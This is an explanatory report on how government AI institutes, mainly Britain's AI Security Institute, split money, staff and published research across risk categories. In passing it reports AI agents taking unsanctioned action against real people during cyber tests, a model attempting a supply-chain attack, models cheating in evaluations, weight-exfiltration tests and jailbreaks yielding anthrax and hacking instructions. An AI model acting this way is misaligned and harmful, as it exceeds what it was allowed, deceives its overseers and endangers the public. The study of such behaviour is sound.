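# How government AI safety and security institutes divide their money, staff and research among risks

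## What AI institutes do, how they sort risks, and what crowding out would look like

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches the harm they could do. Its name may include "safety", "security" or "standards". The earliest institutes have no power to license or ban a system. They ask developers for access to their models, run tests, report the results to ministers and companies, and support research outside government.

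The first of these institutes began as Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when ministers launched it at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as small technical bodies that have a mandate for the safety of the most advanced models and focus on testing. The European AI Office, set up in early 2024, does similar testing but also enforces EU law. By July 2026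 the international network of institutes had ten members, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

Specialists call these tests evaluations. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described four kinds in an early account of its methods. Automated question sets quickly but shallowly measure what a model knows. In red-teaming, experts spend time trying to get dangerous help from a model or break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people who have a model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. Agent evaluations give a model tools and a goal and track what it does over many steps. An uplift study costs much more to repeat on a new model than a question set does, because it needs new participants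 and supervision.

An institute spends its resources on staff, computing, outside contracts and partnerships, and research grants. Staff design and run tests, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff. Computing is another large need. AISI has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, and this in-kind support may not appear in its own budget. Contracts and partnerships bring in skills the institute lacks. In 2023 AISI worked with cybersecurity experts at Trail of Bits to assess how much language models help novice attackers, and with the company Faculty AI on ways to bypass safeguards. Grants go to outside researchers, who propose their own projects within the scope of a funding call.

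### The risk categories

The fullest public list of categories is in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which divides risk into six domains.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People using AI to attack computer systems | Tests of whether a model can find software flaws or write malware |
| Dual-use science, or "chem-bio" | AI skill in science that could also help someone make a weapon | A set of 101 microbiology questions |
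| Criminal misuse | People using AI to commit other crimes | Asking a model how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors, and grading how much help it gives |
| Autonomous systems, or loss of control | AI systems taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight | A test of whether a model can secretly copy out a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, while doing a legitimate task |
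| Societal resilience | Harm that emerges as AI spreads through the economy, services and infrastructure | Markets becoming unstable because many AI agents interact in them |
| Human influence | AI manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | A chat game in which one player must work out whether the other, who may be an AI, is lying |

In the microbiology example, from the AI Safety Institute's (AISI's) 2024 account, model accuracy on the questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. AISI leaves its work on dual-use science out of its research agenda. Other governments usually refer to CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons rather than dual-use science.

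Three further headings in the agenda name remedies. Safeguards are measures that stop people misusing a model, and AISI tests them with, for example, a benchmark of harmful tasks that an AI agent should refuse. Control means restraining a system that may not share its developers' aims, for instance by having a second model monitor it. Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend; one AISI project looks for mathematical guarantees that a trained system will be honest. Spending on a remedy seldom addresses only one risk, since better safeguards, for example, may hinder both hackers and would-be poisoners.

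AISI uses "systemic AI safety" to mean protecting the social systems and infrastructure in which people use AI. But in EU law, a "systemic risk" is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) summarises the four that the EU's code of practice puts first as CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

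The risk categories overlap. If an AI agent breaks into a computer network during a test, a cyber specialist can treat the result as evidence of what a criminal could do with the model, and a researcher who studies loss of control can treat it as evidence of what the model could do if it escaped oversight. AISI plans tests of this sort, in which a model tries to attack a developer's own systems and steal model weights. Its agenda assigns them to the autonomous systems team, working with the cyber team, so any division of their cost between the two categories would be a convention.

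Manipulation changes category even more often. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper, listed persuasion under both "dual-use capabilities" and "societal impacts". In 2024, AISI reported, under its cyber research, a test in which a model invented a convincing social media persona that could be used to spread disinformation. The later agenda has a separate heading for human influence, but describes the deception game in the table as also relevant to loss of control.

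Other bodies use different schemes. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes one that lists bias alongside loss of control and puts labour markets and market concentration under systemic risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sorts mainly by type of work, and its areas include risk assessment, development and societal resilience. The same projects would yield different totals under each scheme.

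### How a few risks could come to dominate

The worry about institutes' priorities rests on a causal chain that begins when governments name risks in official texts. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, though they also called fairness, bias and privacy critically important. Six months later, negotiators at a summit in Seoul singled out chemical and biological weapons and the ability of models to evade human oversight. The American list is shorter. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the home page of US CAISI under its latest name, commits the centre to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" when it evaluates threats to national security.

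Institutes then build tests for the risks on the list. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, answer fears that models will aid cyber attacks or resist control with "let's measure that risk". They report that AISI's sets of tests took thousands of hours to build, and that after the Seoul summit the institute began working out specific thresholds for the capabilities in the summit text.

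The evidence is thinner for the next step in the story, in which test results attract money and staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments partly rely on evaluations in major decisions about releasing models, but this doesn't show that evaluations affect budgets. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 account provides closer evidence, because it says AISI chose its first areas partly because it already had the skills in-house or could find a partner with them. An institute that hires cyber specialists one year will find it easier to propose cyber work the next. France's institute advises evaluators short of time and money to first ask which decision their work will inform. This advice could have a similar effect, because it favours risks about which somebody already has a decision to make.

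Risks that nobody named or that are hard to measure end up losing out. This is an example of the streetlight effect, the tendency to study what is easy to measure rather than what matters most. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that policy which waits for existing evidence will neglect problems that are hard to study. Their example is bias. Researchers can easily spot a model insulting a group of people and train it to stop, but the model may still link that group with worse words and ideas, which is much harder to detect. *Whose Safety?* (2026) gives some idea of what the field finds easy to measure. Of the 2,182 safety papers it counted, 93.8% rely on automated metrics and about 1% study people. Research on societal resilience, by contrast, needs interviews, case studies and field observation.

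Difficulty of measurement cannot explain the decision to drop bias as a focus of AISI's work, because AISI had already measured it. In a 2024 test, a model advised a teenager keen on French and History to become a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. That result is as precise as any from a cyber test. Yet when ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, their department said it would no longer focus on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported alarm at the decision from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The political choice to rename the institute can explain why bias was dropped.

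Security risks were also hard to measure at first. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies in the EU code. Of the questions relevant to the code, on average 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to invent facts and 31.2% its reliability, which leaves about 7% for everything else. No questions covered evading human oversight or self-replication. The result depends on the choice of benchmarks, since the researchers' own survey of what developers use included SecureBio, a specialist biology test, but their final six did not. Even so, it suggests that some risks are measurable today because somebody paid to make them so, and that new spending could make other risks measurable too.

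A lopsided budget may also reflect a deliberate division of labour. AISI prioritises severe harms and threats to national security, risks that the most advanced models make worse, and work that suits a government body. The founding paper argued that only governments can run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Araujo and colleagues add that the agencies responsible for each sector are better placed to handle AI's effects there. On this view, an institute may rightly spend little on a risk such as hiring discrimination, provided that someone else is funding work on it.

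### Four claims and one invented budget

Crowding out means that one category gets less money because another got more. Critics of these priorities often conflate this with three other claims: that a category gets little money, that its share of the total has fallen, and that it gets less money than before.

Crowding out is the gap between the money a category receives and the larger amount it would have received had the other category not grown. Nobody can observe that larger amount. Because the comparison is not with last year's budget, a category can be crowded out even while its funding rises. It can also lose money without being crowded out, as when a finance ministry cuts every programme by a tenth.

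An invented institute shows how far the claims can come apart.

| Category | Year 1 | Share | Year 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and chem-bio | £20m | 50% | £78m | 65% |
| Loss of control | £12m | 30% | £30m | 25% |
| Societal resilience | £8m | 20% | £12m | 10% |
| Total | £40m | 100% | £120m | 100% |

Societal resilience's share has halved while its funding has grown by half, so the second claim is true of it and the third is false. Whether £12m is "little" depends on the size of the problem and on what other funders do. The table doesn't show whether the fourth claim is true, because at least three different histories fit the same figures.

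In one possible history, the finance ministry offered new money for security and loss of control on condition that the institute spend it on nothing else, and decided separately on the extra £4m for societal resilience. Societal resilience would have received £12m even without the security money, so nothing was crowded out.

Suppose instead that the ministry raised the total to £120m with no conditions. The institute planned to keep societal resilience at a fifth of the total, or £24m, but a startling cyber result led managers to move £12m of that into cyber work. Crowding out is then £24m − £12m = £12m, even though the budget for societal resilience rose that year.

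Alternatively, the startling cyber result may have come first and persuaded the ministry to enlarge the whole institute. In that case, funding for societal resilience would have stayed at £8m without the result, and the formula gives £8m − £12m = −£4m. The negative figure means that the growth of cyber work increased societal funding.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a category gets little money, a critic needs a breakdown of one year's spending and something to compare it with, such as the expected harm or the sums available elsewhere. A claim that its share is falling needs at least two years of figures under the same headings, and the headings have changed. AISI had a "societal impacts" area in 2023 and 2024. Its later agenda has separate headings for human influence and societal resilience, and describes the second as a new activity for 2025. The headings alone would suggest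 that one programme had ended and an entirely new one had begun. A claim that funding is falling needs cash amounts, adjusted for inflation.

Showing that one risk has crowded out another requires evidence about decisions: a record of a transfer between teams, a fixed limit on total resources, a proposal that managers turned down for lack of capacity, or a comparison with a similar institute where the favoured category did not grow. Even teams with ample budgets can compete for the same engineers or the same few days of access to an unreleased model.

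Public records show more about grants than about budgets or staffing. Budget lines usually give only an institute's total, and much of that spending serves several risk categories at once. For example, AISI has teams for the general science of evaluations and for drawing out a model's full abilities, and both support its cyber and loss-of-control work. Staff lists show which teams people are on, but they miss outside partners and those who split their time. Funders tend to publish the projects they support, though the list also depends on who applied, and an award is a promise to spend over several years.

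Publication counts tend to understate the security work that, on the crowding-out account, is taking the money, because institutes withhold some of it. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it would publish only a select portion of its results and hold back sensitive or national security material. Canada's institute has advised evaluators to withhold sensitive details of CBRN and cyber tests. Counts can also mislead in the wider field when they sort papers by technique instead of by risk. *Whose Safety?* reports that interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers, but a paper on red-teaming may concern bioweapons, fraud or insults.

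## The UK institute's core budget and staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) started with £100 million, according to an early version of its "About" page preserved on the grants database GrantForward. This is the amount ministers gave to the taskforce in 2023. It was start-up funding, so it isn't comparable with the annual budgets that followed.

Those annual figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI until July 2026. In April 2025, DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million from its research budget for 2025/26, the financial year that ended in March 2026. That was about 0.5% of the department's £13.9 billion. In June 2025, the government's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, included £240 million for AISI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that this came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities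 Action Plan, a programme to expand the use of AI in Britain. The £2 billion also included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies.

In October, DSIT (2025) published a plan that spread the £240 million evenly over the four years after 2025/26. The last two columns of the table show the plan in 2025/26 prices, assuming inflation of 2% a year, the Bank of England's target.

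| Financial year | Planned budget | In 2025/26 prices | Real change from 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66.0m | – |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.8m | −10.9% |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £57.7m | −12.6% |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £56.5m | −14.3% |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55.4m | −16.0% |

In cash terms, the budget falls by £6 million, or 9%, in the first year and then stays flat. Over four years, the plan gives AISI £24 million less than the £264 million it would have received at £66 million a year. In real terms, the budget falls by 16% by 2029/30, or by 19% if inflation is 3% a year.

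DSIT commented on the figures only in a footnote, where it said the funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations". AISI could maintain its operations on less money if 2025/26 included one-off costs, but DSIT didn't mention any. If salaries and computing become more expensive, AISI will have to find savings or do a little less each year on a flat budget.

Of the plan's nine lines, only those for AISI and Britain's contributions to EU programmes are lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. DSIT explains at length that the EU drop results from a guarantee scheme winding down and an automatic correction to what Britain pays. Over the same period, the annual budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, rises from £184 million to £400 million.

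These figures are plans, and DSIT reserved the right to move money between years and programmes. They also exclude an extra £120 million that the government announced in October 2026. But for a year before that announcement, AISI was planning around a nearly fixed total. Under a fixed total, money for a new team has to come from existing work, so new teams could have crowded out existing work, but this is not proof that they did.

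Two other published figures don't match the plan. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute still advertised "£66m in funding per financial year" on its website, although the planned figure had dropped to £60 million in April. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, puts the government's backing at £360 million but doesn't specify the years. The official figures for 2025/26 to 2029/30 total £306 million.

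### From one researcher to more than a hundred

Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI), recalled in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that when he joined the government in June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher, who advised the secretary of state on policy. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. In DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the department's top civil servant said AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The technical team therefore roughly tripled in about two years, though "technical staff" may be a broader group than "technical researchers".

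The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees probably refers to AISI's technical staff alone. AISI also employs people in policy, operations and strategy, so its total staff must be larger.

Salaries for those technical staff probably account for a minority of the budget. According to The Star, pay outside the senior leadership goes up to £145,000 a year. A hundred people on that maximum would cost £14.5 million, about 24% of £60 million, before pensions and employer's taxes. The real figure could be higher, because AISI has more than 100 technical staff, or lower, because many must earn less than the maximum. Either way, a good deal of money is left for other staff, computing and outside contracts, and much of that spending would not show up in a headcount by team.

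The Star reports that many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. An institute that depends on such recruits can't expand a team quickly, even with more money.

### The change of name in 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks he had in mind. The institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly.

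The change added one new team, which works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on criminal misuse. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle gave no budget or staff numbers for the team.

Loss of control remained within the institute's remit. Kyle ended his letter with a warning from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that danger may come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that Britain must not ignore such risks.

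Ministers insisted that none of this changed the institute's priorities. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on".

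AISI's earlier record supports much of this claim of continuity. In May 2024 its advisory board already included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The test results it published that month covered cyber, chem-bio, safeguards and autonomous systems. However, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put "both AI safety and security" in scope in the institute's 2023 founding paper, and AISI tested models for bias in 2024. The claim is therefore fair for cyber, chem-bio and loss of control, but wrong about bias, which ministers ruled out as a focus, and about crime, for which the institute gained a team.

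The Ada Lovelace Institute was alarmed that the change would affect work on bias, but Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research institute AI Now, was concerned about the quality of the security work. Her objection was not about that work's share of the budget, so it would apply even if AISI's priorities had never changed. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the use of AI in defence, where attackers could exploit a model's weaknesses or extract sensitive data from it. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear such systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. The press release for the renaming had also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests.

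The trade journalist Tom Quinn compared the renaming to a shift in Washington, where President Trump had recently revoked a 2023 order meant to reduce AI's potential harm to consumers, workers and national security.

The government answered that other parts of DSIT were responsible for work on bias. Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds work on bias and discrimination, and to the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that AI systems are safe and responsible. The strength of this answer depends on how much money those programmes have. Kyle defended the wider change by saying that it matched what the public expects of such an institute, and that Britain could not seize the opportunities of AI without reducing its risks.

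### The research agenda of May 2025

Three months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute published its research agenda, which covers six risk domains. Two general teams serve all six. Science of Evaluations works on making test results accurate and useful for decisions, and Capabilities Post-Training makes sure that a poor set-up doesn't make a dangerous model look harmless.

The teams for cyber, crime and autonomous systems work in a similar way. They identify how AI could cause serious harm, test models for the abilities or behaviour involved, and use the results to look for remedies. The cyber team had built more than 80 automated tests by the time of the agenda. It also used "expert probing", in which mixed groups of cyber and AI specialists red-team a model to find the upper limit of its abilities. It planned to add simulated company networks and uplift studies with novices.

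The autonomous systems team borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to map how people might lose control of an AI system. To study whether a model could copy itself across the internet, the team broke that ability down into smaller skills and wrote 50 tasks to test them.

The criminal misuse team used a simpler method. It worked with government partners to write requests for help with crimes, reworded the requests to make a large set, and had a language model grade the answers. These tests used only text and a single exchange, and measured a model's willingness to help but not whether its help would work. AISI planned studies with human participants to fill that gap. It was also exploring ways to combat AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

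AISI said that the agenda leaves out its work on dual-use science and, more generally, that its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and objectives. The agenda therefore doesn't describe the dual-use science team's tests, plans or size. AISI's accounts may also understate what the government spends on chem-bio risks from AI. Kyle wrote in his letter that the institute assesses dual-use scientific capabilities in close collaboration with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which may pay for its own share of the work.

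### The search for a split by risk

No public document appears to divide AISI's budget or staff by risk category. The budget tables of April and October 2025 have one line for the whole institute. In the performance report and financial review of its 2025–26 accounts, DSIT repeated the £240 million figure but did not say how much AISI had spent, because AISI was a directorate inside the department. The accounts show DSIT's separate bodies individually, including one that received only £10 million.

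DSIT's spending plans are no more informative, because its request to Parliament for 2026–27 puts AI under a heading that also covers broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator (DSIT, 2026). Capital spending under that heading, where DSIT counts research, rises from £238 million to £451 million. DSIT attributes the increase mainly to more public computing for AI research and to the Sovereign AI Unit. A £6 million cut to AISI would not be noticeable in a total that size.

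Ministers have described the institute's work to Parliament without breaking down its cost. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain regulatory powers, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, named cyber and chem-bio risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as examples of its research. In March 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a question about AI evading human control by describing how AISI works with developers to measure capabilities and find weaknesses.

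Freedom of information requests have produced figures for single events. DSIT's *Response* (2024) put the department's cost for the Bletchley Park summit at £27.7 million, equal to 42% of AISI's budget for 2025/26. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) partly answered a request about the guests and budget of a conference AISI planned to hold in San Francisco. A request for staff numbers by team would be easy to write, but officials could withhold some of the numbers on national security grounds.

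Counting named staff is one possible substitute. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists dozens of contributors by first name but doesn't give their teams. An outsider could match many of the names to teams through published papers, but this method, like counting publications, would undercount chem-bio and other sensitive work.

Even a staff member's team may not show which risk they work on. A headcount would probably list the red team that Xander Davies leads at AISI under safeguards, but its attacks on chatbots have concerned both biological weapons and cyber misuse. When a New York Times reporter visited in May 2026, AISI's experts sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. Davies's team had also recently extracted hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

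Job adverts are a weaker guide. They can show that a team exists, that it is hiring and what skills it wants. But a team that keeps losing people may advertise as often as one that is growing, and a single advert can cover several teams. In May 2024, for example, AISI was recruiting research engineers and research scientists across its London teams. Adverts and staff names together can help show when AISI started working on a new subject, but they can't be used to work out what percentage of its staff work on each one.

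The institute's own lists of subjects also don't reliably show what it works on. In June 2026, AISI's "About" page gave seven examples of research areas, which didn't include dual-use science or criminal misuse. A reader relying on that list might have concluded that AISI had stopped its chem-bio work, although the anthrax test had taken place only weeks earlier.

### The 2026 move and the directors' letter

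In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Sovereign AI Unit and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, moved to a new business and science department. The government's page for AISI now lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT.

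Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, worried that AISI would lose momentum. He said that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of the most advanced models. Ruth Anderson replied for the government that a dedicated AI minister would now attend cabinet, and confirmed that UK Research and Innovation would keep its £9.22 billion research budget. In Computer Weekly's account, she gave no similar figure for AISI.

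The move makes AISI's budget harder to track, because DSIT planned the £60 million a year and later spending will appear in another department's accounts. It also weakens the government's answer on bias, because Kyle said in 2025 that his department would deal with bias outside the institute, and that department no longer exists.

AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, warned Burnham about the speed of AI development in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which they wrote on 29 November and the government published the next day. Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They called it highly uncertain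 how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they said they believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

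Both passages of the letter concern loss of control, so AISI still advises the prime minister on that subject despite the emphasis on security since 2025. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that a minister had already told Parliament in June that the government was supporting AISI's work on alignment "in particular". Neither passage of the letter mentions funding, so this is evidence of attention to the subject, not of spending on it.

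Burnham's remarks covered both loss of control and cyber attack. He told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies under the third principle. If AISI had to supply them, this would be a new job that its core budget did not allow for, as DSIT had set that budget to maintain current operations.

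## What the UK institute publishes, by risk category

This section uses AISI's publications because its budget tables and staff lists don't show how it divides its effort among risks. The publications show what AISI has chosen to report, and when. Its website has a blog and a separate research list, which had at least 49 AISI entries by June 2026. Some work appears on both, such as AISI's paper *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the table below uses only the blog to avoid counting such work twice.

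### The count

The table covers 101 posts, from January 2024 to 17 November 2026. Nearly all are listed on AISI's site. Another four, from 2024 and 2025, appear only in an April 2026 copy of AISI's blog feed.

Each post counts as one item, whatever its length, and goes under the risk that its title and summary are mainly about. Loss of control includes work on alignment, control and oversight. Safeguards have their own row because many protect against several kinds of misuse. A post about testing methods goes under methods unless it concerns one particular risk. News of grants and partnerships goes in the last row, with posts that cover several risks or none.

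The figures in brackets follow a looser rule. A post counts towards every risk its title or summary mentions, so it can appear in several rows. A grant announcement counts towards the risk it addresses.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack and defence | 1 (2) | 1 (2) | 9 (14) |
| Chem-bio | 0 (2) | 0 (0) | 2 (2) |
| Loss of control | 2 (3) | 7 (9) | 9 (11) |
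| Safeguards and model security | 0 (1) | 6 (7) | 1 (4) |
| Criminal misuse | 0 (0) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) |
| Human influence | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Societal resilience, including jobs | 0 (1) | 1 (2) | 2 (4) |
| Evaluation methods and tools | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| News and general posts | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 24 | 36 | 41 |

The table sorts every post by title and summary because AISI's own tags are a poor guide to risk category. In 2024 AISI put 18 of its 24 posts under "Organisation", including the one with its first detailed results on cyber and chem-bio. The tag on its *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* page covers hacking tests, a benchmark for self-replication and interviews about automating AI research. AISI files its work on fraud under societal resilience, although its research agenda treats crime as a separate domain. Fifteen of the 41 posts from 2026 have no tag on the list, though seven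 of those have one in the feed.

The biggest change is in cyber, which went from one post in 2025 to nine in 2026. The nine appeared between 5 March and 23 July, and one is a borderline case about an exercise in which AISI's engineers used AI models to look for security mistakes in their own cloud platform.

The UK institute's output on societal risks held steady as its output on cyber grew. It published three posts on societal resilience and human influence combined in 2025, and four in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Their share of all posts about a particular risk or about safeguards went from 16% to 15%, while cyber's rose from 5% to 35%. Under the looser rule, the two societal categories stayed at 16% and cyber rose from 8% to 37%. The share that fell was safeguards, from 32% to 4% under the stricter rule and from 28% to 11% under the looser one.

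The ranking of cyber and loss of control is much less stable. Four of the 2026 posts under loss of control are about AI agents that misbehaved in cyber tests or simulated attacks. One reports that agents in a routine cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A later post examines why one of those models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. The other two cover similar attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations and cheating by models in AISI's cyber evaluations. These posts are under loss of control because the models did things nobody had asked them to do. Moving them to cyber would break the tie at nine posts each, leaving cyber with 13 and loss of control with five.

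Conference papers offer a small check on the 2025 column. AISI (2025) listed ten papers for that year's NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Four were on loss of control, including one at a workshop, and there were two each on safeguards, evaluation science and "resilience in the real world". Loss of control was therefore the largest category here too, and none of the ten papers was about jobs. The two resilience papers were mostly about security. One introduced a benchmark for security flaws in code written by AI, and the other reported on a public competition in which 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules and succeeded more than 60,000 times.

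### Three studies of people and the economy

The few posts on society include some large studies. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 19 language models could change people's political opinions. Researchers from AISI and several universities ran three experiments on 707 political issues with more than 76,000 adults in Britain, and published the results in *Science*.

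Participants rated their agreement with a position, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also tested eight strategies in the model's instructions, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one percentage point. Extra training mattered more than model size, and a small model trained to choose persuasive replies could match or beat much larger ones.

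The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims the models had made. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI warns that this does not mean false claims persuade people better than true ones. A model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable facts.

The study can't show how much AI changes opinions in ordinary life. Its strongest effects came from long conversations full of information. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* cautions that people may be unwilling to have such conversations outside an experiment.

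The second study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), examines what AI agents can do in the economy. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, all using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Stein used automated classification to sort the tools into perception tools, which let an agent read data; reasoning tools, which let it analyse data; and action tools, which let it change something, for example by sending an email or editing a file. To estimate the stakes, he matched the tools to occupations in O*NET, an American government database that rates how much the decisions in each job matter.

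The share of action tools in total use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives a starting figure of 24%. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Finance stood out among the higher-stakes uses. The number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that could make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 one year later. Many of them handled cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

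AISI carried out the project with the Bank of England. Stein describes one danger of obvious interest to the Bank, that many agents with access to bank accounts could cause a bank run by withdrawing money at once in response to the same news. Stein says that such risks are still mostly theoretical. The study tracks a condition that would make them possible, but its download figures cover only 42,498 tools, about a quarter of the total, and a download doesn't prove that an agent used the tool.

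AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes the third study, a pilot randomised trial on productivity at work. Researchers recruited 500 people online and assigned them to four office-style tasks. Some of them had help from a leading early-2025 language model and the others did not. The table gives the effect of access to the model.

| Task | Quality of work | Time taken | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
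| Monitoring a process | +22% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting technical specifications | +23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Planning and prioritising work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Explaining information to others | No clear change | −42% | +102% |
| All four tasks | +25% | No clear change | +61% |

These estimates are rough, as AISI acknowledges. If each person did one task, only about 125 people did each task. The average gain in quality is larger than either of the clear gains on single tasks, which suggests that at least one of the tasks marked "no clear change" had a large but very uncertain effect. The last column also depends on assuming that a score of 10 after five minutes is as good as a score of 20 after ten. AI graders marked the answers, and they agreed least with human graders on the planning task.

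The pilot bears only indirectly on job losses, because an employer whose workers finish a task faster may give them more to do or may need fewer of them. AISI plans to address job losses more directly by testing how well AI agents do the same tasks with little human input. It chose types of work that occur in all 412 of Britain's official occupational groups, but it can't yet say whether gains on single tasks add up to gains across a whole job.

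These three studies all produced definite numbers, so, as with bias, difficulty of measurement can't explain why AISI publishes so few like them. The cost of recruiting participants may explain part of it, but the agent-tools study had no participants, and AISI could update it cheaply by collecting newly published tools.

### Why chem-bio looks small and cyber looks large

The table has only two posts mainly about chem-bio, and AISI published both on 26 October 2026. One reports that removing hazardous data before training can stop a protein model from learning dangerous skills, though the protection may not last if a user trains the model further. The other examines whether AI coding agents can rebuild specialist biology tools from limited information, which would make restricting access to the original tools less effective. Both posts are about protective measures rather than how much a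 leading chatbot would help somebody trying to make a weapon.

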